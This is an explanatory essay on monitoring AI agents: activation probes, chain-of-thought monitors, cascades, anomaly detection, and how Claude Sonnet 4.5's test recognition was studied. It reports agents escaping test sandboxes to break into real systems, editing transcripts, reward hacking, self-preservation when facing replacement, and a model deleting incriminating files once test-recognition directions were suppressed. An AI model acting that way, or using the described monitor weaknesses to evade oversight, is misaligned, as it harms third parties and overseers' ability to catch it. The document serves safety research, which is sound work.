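Testing a representation's effects by suppressing it takes a controlled experiment, and nobody can run one for every action an agent takes. A monitor can use only data from the current run. But its task is easier than that of the predictors in CHIVE's quiz, because it only has to flag actions that look unsafe, not identify which part of the prompt caused them. Internal monitors may therefore still be worth using, even though internal tools failed on that quiz. They are worth using if they catch bad actions that a text monitor misses, or help to dismiss the text monitor's false alarms, with an overhead developers will accept.

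### What each monitor reads

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server. It reads the request, writes out some reasoning, calls a tool that deletes a folder, and reports that it has finished. An action monitor can fire once the agent has written the call, but this can prevent the deletion only if the system holds each call until the monitor has checked it. A chain-of-thought monitor can fire sooner, at a sentence such as "the backup may not have finished, but I'll delete the originals anyway". A probe can read activations at every token, including the tokens of the request, so it can fire before the agent has written anything.

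| | Actions and final text | Chain of thought | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest alarm | When the agent has written the action | When a suspicious step appears in the reasoning | While the model is processing the request |
| Cost | Another model reads the text | The same, usually with far more text | Very low, since the activations already exist |
| Typical misses | Harmful steps that look ordinary one at a time | Reasons that the model leaves out or misstates | Cases unlike the probe's training examples |
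| What a person can check afterwards | The action | A readable sentence | A score |

Running a linear probe costs far less than checking outputs with a second language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that using a second model to check every interaction could double the cost if it is about as capable as the first. A linear probe on an activation of 5,000 numbers needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, whereas a language model with ten billion parameters needs roughly ten billion. Internal monitors also require access to the activations. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet normally receives only text, so it has to rely on output monitors or on whatever monitors the developer runs.

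### Chain of thought is output that can also be part of the mechanism

A chain-of-thought monitor is an output monitor, but the text it reads may also be part of the model's computation. A language model has a fixed number of layers, say 30. Activations can pass information to later tokens, but only at higher layers, so the model can do at most 30 dependent steps before it writes something. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, where a new chain of steps can begin from it. A calculation that needs more than 30 dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text.

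Researchers can test whether a model used its written reasoning to reach its answer. If a model writes out the partial products of a long multiplication, they can alter one of them and let the model continue. The model was using the text if the final answer changes accordingly, whereas the text was closer to a commentary if the answer stays the same. Activation patching is the same kind of test, but it changes internal activations instead of a written step. When the altered step changes the answer accordingly, a chain-of-thought monitor is reading part of the mechanism without a probe or autoencoder.

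The argument applies only to behaviour that takes many steps. An agent planning a break-in over several days probably has to write down much of the plan, but it might decide to delete a folder within the forward pass for a single token.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the long kind. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor wasn't running at the time. This is the company's own judgement about one incident, but it is plausible because investigators could later work from about 1,300 transcripts.

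The evaluation organisation METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A text monitor should therefore read a copy of the transcript that the agent can't edit. Henry also observes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations, and that investigators couldn't query the main model involved, so the incident provides no evidence about what an internal monitor would have caught.

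Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on models continuing to write their reasoning down. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) discusses a news report that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. If models stopped writing their reasoning down, probes would become more important but harder to build, because people often use the written reasoning to decide which training examples show bad behaviour.

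### Ways to join two monitors

The cheapest design is a cascade. A probe reads everything and passes only doubtful cases to a text monitor. Kramár and colleagues use two cut-offs. If $p(S)$ is the probe's score for a text $S$, the decision is

$$\text{cascade}(S) = \begin{cases} \text{safe} & \text{if } p(S) \leq \tau_1 \\ \text{the text monitor's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p(S) < \tau_2 \\ \text{unsafe} & \text{if } p(S) \geq \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

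The compute per text is about $c_{\text{probe}} + r\,c_{\text{text}}$, where $r$ is the share of texts that score between the cut-offs. The text monitor doesn't check texts outside this range, even if the probe misclassifies them, so developers have to set $\tau_1$ low enough that few bad cases fall below it.

Another design gives every action to both monitors and combines their scores into one. This can flag an action that each monitor scores as slightly suspicious but neither would flag alone. The design saves no money, and someone has to fit the weight given to each score, using examples that have both scores and a known correct label.

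The simplest design raises an alarm when either monitor fires. It catches the most and also produces the most false alarms. Some developers may prefer to alert a person only when both fire. A cascade without the upper cut-off applies the same rule, except that the text monitor reads only the cases the probe flags.

### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad. The text monitor catches 80% of bad actions and the probe catches 70%, and each gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. These are good monitors by ordinary standards. Out of a million actions, 100 are bad, and the text monitor flags 80 of them along with 9,999 harmless ones. The probability that one of its alarms is right is

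$$\frac{80}{80 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.8\%$$

If the monitors err independently, the probe also flags 56 (70%) of those 80 bad actions and about 100 (1%) of the 9,999 false alarms. An action that both monitors flag then has about a 36% chance (56 in 156) of being bad.

If the probe also flags half of the text monitor's false alarms, and both monitors still flag the same 56 bad actions, then about 5,000 harmless actions are flagged by both. The probability that an action flagged by both is bad falls to about 1%.

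| Rule for raising an alarm | Bad actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million actions | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor fires | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Both fire, independent errors | 56 | 100 | 36% |
| Both fire, half of the text monitor's false alarms shared | 56 | 5,000 | 1.1% |
| Either fires, independent errors | 94 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Either fires, half of the text monitor's false alarms shared | 94 | 14,999 | 0.6% |

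The probe is equally accurate in every row, with the same 70% and 1%. What changes is how much its alarm adds once the text monitor has fired. The odds that the action is bad rise by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{probe fires} \mid \text{text alarm, bad action})}{P(\text{probe fires} \mid \text{text alarm, harmless action})}$$

which is $0.70/0.01 = 70$ when the errors are independent and $0.70/0.50 = 1.4$ when half are shared. A joint score faces the same problem. If it simply adds the two pieces of evidence as though they were independent, it will be far too confident.

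Internal and output monitors are likely to share false alarms in practice. A security engineer who asks for help testing the company's own defences uses the same words as an attacker, and probably produces many of the same activations. A developer who trains the probe on a text monitor's labels can also create shared errors by accident, because the probe will learn to repeat some of that monitor's mistakes.

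Shared misses do more harm to the rule that flags an action when either monitor raises an alarm. The figure of 94 assumes that the probe catches 14 of the 20 bad actions that the text monitor misses. If the probe catches only bad actions that the text monitor also catches, the total stays at 80 and the probe adds only false alarms.

Combining monitors is useful to the extent that they make different errors. A developer can't learn this from each monitor's accuracy alone, and has to run both on the same actions and count how often both are wrong.

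Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports some evidence that probes and text monitors miss different cases. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by a shortcut its designers didn't want, such as copying the answer key. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, compared average activations on simple, artificial code examples and found a direction that accompanies this behaviour. An internet passage about computer makers tuning their machines for speed tests also activates the direction strongly, which suggests that the direction concerns gaming a measure and not just code. Goodfire's probes caught reward hacking that language models reading the chain of thought had missed.

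This is promising, but catching some cases the text monitor missed is weak evidence that adding an internal monitor helps. An alarm that went off at random on 1% of actions would also catch about 1% of what the text monitor missed. A fairer test would make the text monitor more sensitive until it gave as many false alarms as the two monitors together, then compare how much each setup caught.

Reward hacking is also unusually common. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-weight models and three benchmarks. At a rate of 50%, nearly 99% of the text monitor's alarms in the worked example would be correct, compared with 0.8% when one action in 10,000 is bad. A monitor that works well against cheating during training could therefore produce mostly false alarms if a developer used it to look for sabotage.

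### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in the public version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind them, which aimed to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

A basic probe shows why. It scores every token and takes the average:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{T} x_j$$

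Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $w$ is the direction the probe learned. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags a prompt when the average score is above 0. A prompt of 100 tokens with 20 harmful ones averages 0.2, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens are in a prompt of 10,000, the average drops to about −0.99 and the probe misses them.

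One remedy is to average over short windows and keep the highest result. With windows of ten tokens, a run of harmful tokens scores 5 however long the prompt is. The price is that a long prompt offers more windows in which an innocent passage might score highly by chance. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed a related method in 2025, which keeps a running average that gives most weight to recent tokens:

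$$a_j = \tfrac{1}{2} f(x_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{j-1}$$

The score for the whole text is the highest value of $a_j$. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses windows of ten tokens, with learned weights for the tokens in each window. They didn't train it on long prompts, because that would have been over ten times as expensive for similar results. The new design handled long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training data. The problems of monitoring conversations with several turns and attempts to get round safety training were still only partly solved.

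The selected probe performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The score counts both kinds of error and weights false alarms on harmless requests most heavily. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Another setting beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which means Flash processed no more than about one in fifty requests if the prompts are of similar length.

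A cascade could beat both of its parts only if their errors differed to some extent. Kramár and colleagues attribute this difference to the language model's generality, which helps it handle unfamiliar kinds of prompt better. They also cite two Anthropic studies, from 2025 and 2026, as evidence that probes are a promising way to detect misuse with little compute, and the 2025 study also examined cascades. But all of Kramár and colleagues' results concern requests from users. A probe that detects a request for malware mostly detects the subject of a text, which is easier than detecting that an agent's own intentions have gone wrong.

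OpenAI monitors its own models with a longer cascade, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which was published in August after the Hugging Face breach. Classifiers read activations at every token a model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more and more computation. The investigators examine tool actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

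OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. For its stronger Astra models, it extended the requirement to all uses that involve tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses, in total, roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored, though this varies widely. Probes need far less than that, so the later stages presumably use most of it.

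By October the system had four layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams look for weaknesses. The system mostly uses internal evidence to choose what to investigate, then uses text and actions to establish what happened.

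Each layer can also drop true alarms. If each of four layers passes on 90% of the bad cases it receives, only about 66% reach a person. The most useful measure of such a system is therefore the share of planted bad runs that lead to a human response, rather than the share that the probes flag.

### A probe for agents' tool calls

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at Barclays, tested whether probes could warn about an agent's next action before it happened. They used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and recorded conversations in which an agent sometimes calls a tool and sometimes answers directly. At each step they averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the agent acted. One probe predicted whether the step required a tool, and another predicted whether the next tool call carried low, medium or high risk.

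Each probe had two versions, one that read the raw activations and one that read the features of a sparse autoencoder. On unseen conversations from the same dataset, the raw-activation version did better on every measure. Without any adjustment, the probes had mixed results on a different benchmark of tool use.

| | GPT-OSS, raw | GPT-OSS, features | Gemma, raw | Gemma, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
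| Tool needed, accuracy | 81.8% | 75.3% | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Risk level, accuracy | 94.0% | 90.3% | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, macro-F1 | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.855 | 0.668 |
| Tool needed, new benchmark | 84.7% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Risk level, new benchmark | 52.2% | 46.6% | 52.9% | 43.7% |

Macro-F1 is a better guide than accuracy here because it gives each risk level equal weight, and nearly 90% of the tool calls were low-risk. Labelling every call low-risk would have been right 88.8% of the time on the GPT-OSS test, so the feature-based probe's 90.3% accuracy is only a small improvement. That probe caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 20 others as high-risk. The raw version, tested on a slightly different set of steps, caught 64 of 83 and wrongly flagged 8. Its detection and false-alarm rates, about 77% and 0.9%, are close to those in the worked example. If dangerous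 calls were as rare as one in 10,000, false alarms would again far outnumber correct detections.

Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels from keywords in the tools' names and functions, so sending an email or running code counted as high risk and searching counted as low. A simple program that looked up the tool's name would reproduce these labels almost perfectly as soon as the agent wrote the call. The probe's only advantage is that it warns slightly earlier. On the new benchmark, the probe also rated all five steps of a share-trading task as high-risk, including one that only looked up account information.

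The case for the probe that detects whether a tool is needed is stronger, because an agent that wrongly fails to call a tool leaves no call to inspect. When Tatsat and Shater replayed 760 conversations, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the feature-based probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. It had flagged 74% of all the steps that needed a tool in the main test, so it did about as well where the agent went wrong as it did overall, as a monitor should if its errors differ from the agent's. But it also flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool. The study didn't test a language model reading the same conversations, so it can't show whether the probe's errors differ from a text monitor's.

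Tatsat and Shater accept that raw probes predict better, but defend the autoencoder as a way for people to inspect alarms. For Gemma, the features that contributed most to the risk probe had labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication", which would help someone reviewing an alarm. The top features for predicting whether a tool was needed had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences". These labels are also useful, because they suggest that the probe may be responding to the subject and format of the text rather than to a decision to use a tool.

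Removing the ten leading features changed four of ten of the GPT-OSS probe's decisions. This shows that the probe depends on those features, but not that the model does. Tatsat and Shater say that testing the model's dependence would require intervening while it generates its action. A developer could use a raw probe to raise alarms and a feature-based probe to help explain them, but the two might fire for different reasons, so an explanation of one wouldn't necessarily apply to the other.

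### When the explanation is the monitor

These monitors all detect signs that someone has described in advance or labelled in examples, and none contains an explanation of how the model works. Persona features also depend on prior knowledge, since researchers found them by starting from a known kind of misbehaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on theory, has proposed that researchers instead explain why a model normally behaves as it does, then flag any output that has a different cause. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

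Let $D$ be a set of trusted cases in which a model $M$ shows some behaviour $B$, and let $E$ be an explanation of why it does. On a new input $x$, the monitor raises an alarm if

$$M \text{ shows } B \text{ on } x, \text{ but } E \text{ does not account for it}$$

For example, an agent might report that a backup has finished. In the trusted cases, it does so because the files reached the backup server. Later, it gives the same report because something has altered the log. An output monitor would not flag this report, because the wording is identical and a person reading the log would agree with it. ARC calls this sensor tampering, and hopes that an explanation of the report in the trusted cases would not cover the new one.

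Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or activations. This method should raise an alarm only when the model doesn't handle an input by its normal mechanism, whether or not the input looks unusual. Its greatest attraction is that it would need no examples of the bad behaviour, since the most serious failures may be ones nobody has seen yet.

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever an explanation of normal behaviour doesn't cover a case would be hard to make reliable, as GPT-2's name-choosing circuit shows. The rule that the model discards repeated names doesn't cover its correct answers when both names appeared twice, so a monitor built on that rule would raise false alarms on those answers. If an explanation failed to cover 1% of harmless cases, and one case in 10,000 was bad, there would be about 100 false alarms for each bad case. An explanation loose enough to cover every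 case would prevent false alarms, but the monitor would also miss every bad case.

The monitor therefore needs nearly complete explanations that a computer can find and check. ARC thinks requiring proof, as the compact proofs approach does, would be too strict, so it is looking for a mathematical definition of a "heuristic explanation" instead. One leading idea is to presume that parts of a network are statistically independent unless the explanation identifies a connection between them.

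In a 2024 overview of its research, ARC lists several obstacles to this:

- ARC has a framework for measuring how good an explanation is, called surprise accounting, but it is informal and many details are missing.
- Explaining everything a model does will probably be too hard, so the search has to concentrate on behaviour that could be catastrophic.
- The way researchers find an explanation may bias the estimates they make with it.
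- Some weights may have no explanation beyond fitting an average in the data, such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess.
- In the worst case, the method needs every behaviour to have an explanation, and a single behaviour that was a pure coincidence could defeat it.

A critique posted in reply to the overview accepts that flagging unusual behaviour may be useful, but objects to basing the whole programme on one kind of explanation. It argues that neural networks may behave as they do because of particular facts about the world and about learning, and that explanations suited to each phenomenon would capture these facts better than a general theory of independence.

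An ARC researcher conceded part of this. The researcher was comfortable defending the search for mathematical explanations and called the independence assumption a reasonable best guess, but thought ARC had spent too long on more specific requirements. In defence, the researcher said that mechanistic interpretability had achieved "very little in the way of beating baselines at downstream tasks", but regarded ARC's own approach as unproven too.

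The experiments in the overview don't yet test the monitor itself. The main one tests methods for a related problem, estimating how often a small language model will produce a very rare output. A method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than sampling the model's outputs at random, but no better than searching directly for inputs that produce the rare output. Mechanistic anomaly detection would combine explanation and monitoring as closely as possible, but at that stage ARC had no agreed definition of the explanation it needs.

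## Using both kinds of evidence to judge whether a model is safe

A monitor evaluates one action at a time, but a developer also has to judge a whole model, usually before releasing it. The developer might conclude that the model passed its tests and that its internals show no intent to deceive. In both cases the developer looked for a problem and didn't find one, which is reassuring only if the tests resemble real use and the interpretability tools would have detected an intent to deceive if there were one.

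Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates how hard it is to meet both conditions. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. This was Anthropic's first to include mechanistic interpretability tests.

### A model that recognised its tests

The behavioural results were good. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) where the model learned that it would be replaced, it acted to preserve itself about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Claude Opus 4.1.

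But the model also remarked, without prompting, that it was in a test 16.6% of the time in AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. In Apollo's tests, it referred unambiguously to being evaluated 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. When AISI asked the model to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so it may have become more likely to mention tests without becoming better at spotting them. Apollo found that in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and couldn't rule out that this partly explained the low rate of deception.

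Anthropic argued that the test results still counted as evidence, because the model behaved much the same in pilot use as in tests. A monitor built on Sonnet 4 read about 10% of the actions that Sonnet 4.5 took while helping staff with ordinary programming. The monitor found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models, and Sonnet 4.5 didn't try to hide the few lapses the monitor caught. This is useful evidence about ordinary programming, but that work rarely gives a model a chance to blackmail someone.

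Anthropic also used 100 "honeypots", which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody would find out. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them, but it remarked on the test more than 80% of the time. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$:

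$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 tests the limit is about 3%. But fewer than 20 of these tests had no remark from the model, and for 20 tests the limit is about 14%. The model may also have recognised some of those as tests without saying so, which wouldn't show in a transcript.

### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic's researchers looked for silent recognition by comparing the final model with a snapshot from earlier in its training. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activation had risen most on tests of misalignment. Several of the top ten concerned fakery or fiction, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks couldn't have caused the rise.

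They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and older models, using only the logits for each next token:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles every change from the old model. The amplified model remarked on tests more often and sooner. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 analysed a chance to tamper with files as though it were real, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. The normal model may therefore have been leaning towards that conclusion without writing it down.

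In the main experiment, the researchers suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. For each direction, the researchers steered the model away from it at every token and repeated the tests.

| Test | Remarked on the test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
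|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9%, mostly 0–5% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the remarks less common, but misaligned actions became more common for only some of the directions. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength. The remarks decreased less, and the model took no misaligned actions. This is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes a model misbehave.

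In one honeypot, the model plays a company's assistant that has been passing the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test. When one of its internal directions associated with testing was suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model had recognised the test without saying so, and that this contributed to its refusal. However, it deleted the files without writing any reasoning about doing so, which is unusual when it misbehaves naturally, so the suppression may simply have impaired its thinking.

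The researchers saw similar effects in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. When they suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model trained a classifier on private user data marked "Do Not Use", while writing that doing so broke the rules. In these conversations, the extra misbehaviour consisted of going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

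Anthropic concludes that the model's good conduct depends partly on recognising tests. The model may not be deceptive, since noticing a test could remind it of its ethical principles. The suppressed directions might also represent both recognition of tests and good conduct, though nothing in the prompt pairs or the features' labels refers to ethics.

Even with a direction suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4. The earlier snapshot was more sensitive to suppression and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, so later training seems to have improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. Features for harmful AI personas also became less active during training. But the suppression experiments targeted representations of tests and fiction, not of an intention to deceive, so the second half of the developer's sentence would need separate evidence.

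### Three standards for an internal finding

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that interpretability could itself be a way to evaluate models, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism each time and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if it specifies what will happen under untested conditions.

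Their example of reproducibility is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the system choose the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men. It would be a bias only if the neuron responds to doctors, and only examples outside the training data can show which one it responds to.

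Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. They rate probes as reproducible and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, partly because the features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. They give both a "maybe" on the other two standards.

Anthropic's claim about Sonnet 4.5 is falsifiable, because suppressing the directions might have changed nothing, as happened on the financial crimes test. But a claim that recognition affects *some* of the model's conduct could still be true after many such results. A claim about specific tests, named in advance, would be easier to refute. Anthropic also tried 14 directions and adjusted the steering strength to get large effects, so the highest figure, 8–9%, probably overstates the typical effect.

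The evidence that the finding is reproducible is mixed. Suppression had a similar effect on an earlier snapshot, on a second set of tests and in the longer conversations. Directions from prompt pairs also worked as well as some from the autoencoder. But the size of the effect varied a lot, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights.

The claim is weakest on prediction. The researchers took ten of the earlier snapshot's answers to each honeypot, 1,000 in all, and checked whether they could use four of the features to separate good answers from bad ones. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features worked only slightly better than chance, and they worked even less well when read from the prompts alone. A developer couldn't use these features to work out which real situations will lead the model to misbehave.

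"Its internals show no intent to deceive" is a worse safety claim than Anthropic's unless the developer says what such an intent would look like and shows that the tool finds it in a model known to have it. Karvonen and colleagues warn that researchers often take readings after a model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intent to deceive. They consider causal claims based on such readings only suggestive.

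### Evidence from later models

Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, another 2025 model, from its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. This was because the model had openly recognised many of the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic suspected that it was silently recognising the others.

Anthropic has since repeated the suppression experiment in another system card, which also describes monitoring features to investigate cases where a model deceived people by leaving out information. By 2026 it was also using features to choose which training transcripts to examine for concerning behaviour. *Section 4b*, an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and selected those in the top 1% for features related to concepts such as deception,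 reward hacking and awareness of tests. The pipeline then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

A model's belief that it is being tested can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the open internet. If they believed they were in a simulation, they may have thought the break-ins harmless and so had less reason for restraint, whereas believing that a situation was a test encouraged good conduct in Sonnet 4.5's honeypots.

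These incidents also show that a search can miss behavioural evidence. Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it omitted a set of transcripts that included a fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in detail, found no others as severe.

System cards provide evidence for a broader judgement about whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't do much serious harm unnoticed. Another, which rests partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment, is that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all situations without Anthropic knowing. Other claims concern misalignment that appears only in certain contexts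 and the safeguards that would limit the damage. The report acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In October, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

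The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. In their judgement, even with behavioural tests and internal tools available, the most persuasive reason to expect no catastrophe was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one.

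### Whether internal evidence can persuade outsiders

Reviewers like METR's have to decide how much to trust findings they can't reproduce. It is easy to see what is wrong when an AI agent deletes evidence of its own misconduct, but a chart of a feature becoming more active is much harder to judge, because the reader has to trust the autoencoder, the feature's label and the company that produced both. One researcher in AI control (the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned) therefore doubts that non-behavioural methods could convince others that a model is deceptive.

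This is a good reason to turn internal findings into behavioural ones. The Sonnet 4.5 study did so, so outsiders can read what the model did with the files. A sceptic could still object that the researchers had tampered with the model. Researchers would have more persuasive evidence if they used the same features to find which details make a test look fake, rewrote the test without those details, and showed what the unaltered model does on it.

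Some internal findings may need less explanation. If features for bioweapons were active while a model wrote a cake recipe, most people would see why this called for an investigation. But they would still want to know whether the features were labelled correctly, and whether the same features are active in thousands of harmless recipes.

A model that misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity to do serious damage is harder to judge, because nobody can responsibly give it that opportunity as a test. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team notes that if a model schemes while avoiding detection, there may be no conclusive evidence, and investigators will have to distinguish malice from occasional harmless failures. Outsiders would then need enough access to the model to repeat the internal experiments.

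### Whether looking inside is more reliable

A search for deceptive circuits inside a model might miss one, because researchers' tools separate the model's overlapping concepts imperfectly and autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule such circuits out. People often argue that internal evidence is essential because a sufficiently capable model could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, while faking its own thoughts would be much harder. One leading interpretability researcher used to accept this argument but rejected it in 2025, arguing that it holds behavioural tests to a standard that internal methods don't meet either.

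The researcher concludes that neither approach is likely to make anyone highly confident that a superintelligent system is safe, and recommends combining several imperfect methods. These should include tools that examine a model's internals, because their errors may differ from those of behavioural tests, though the researcher would prioritise some other methods, such as reading the chain of thought.

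An imperfect internal audit is more informative when it finds something than when it finds nothing. Suppose an audit detects an intent to deceive in 30% of the models that have one, and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. If the developer starts with a 10% suspicion, a positive result raises it to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 40\%$$

A clean result lowers it only to

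$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 7.6\%$$

Google DeepMind's team reaches a similar conclusion without this calculation. It has given up on trying to prove that a whole system is aligned, and wants to use interpretability to gather evidence about particular incidents, such as whether a model that inserted a security flaw was scheming or confused. Current tools provide the least support for claims about a whole system, such as "no intent to deceive".

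### Whether models are too complex to explain

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a more basic doubt. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If such a short description were enough, they suggest, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. Compression also removes unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

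They add that the field's record is poor. In 2020, researchers found that some maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network barely changed when the network's layers were randomised. A pattern that seemed to explain one neuron in the language model BERT disappeared on a different dataset. Researchers took months to explain how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

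These arguments are strongest against complete explanations of whole models. A developer often needs to explain only one behaviour, and that explanation can be short even if nobody can understand the whole model, just as a meteorologist can explain a particular storm. But the point about unusual cases still applies. The explanation "it behaves well because it recognises the test" fits the honeypots better than the financial crimes test, where suppression had no effect. Since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a short explanation that fits most cases may still be wrong about the important ones.

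Hendrycks and Hiscott still support research on model internals. They favour representation engineering, which starts from patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change high-level traits such as honesty. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments have much in common with this approach. Researchers steered the model along directions for broad concepts, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't yet understand the mechanism behind the effect. The AI Frontiers article is therefore a better argument against requiring a circuit diagram before release than against using internal evidence at all.

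### Useful results or complete understanding

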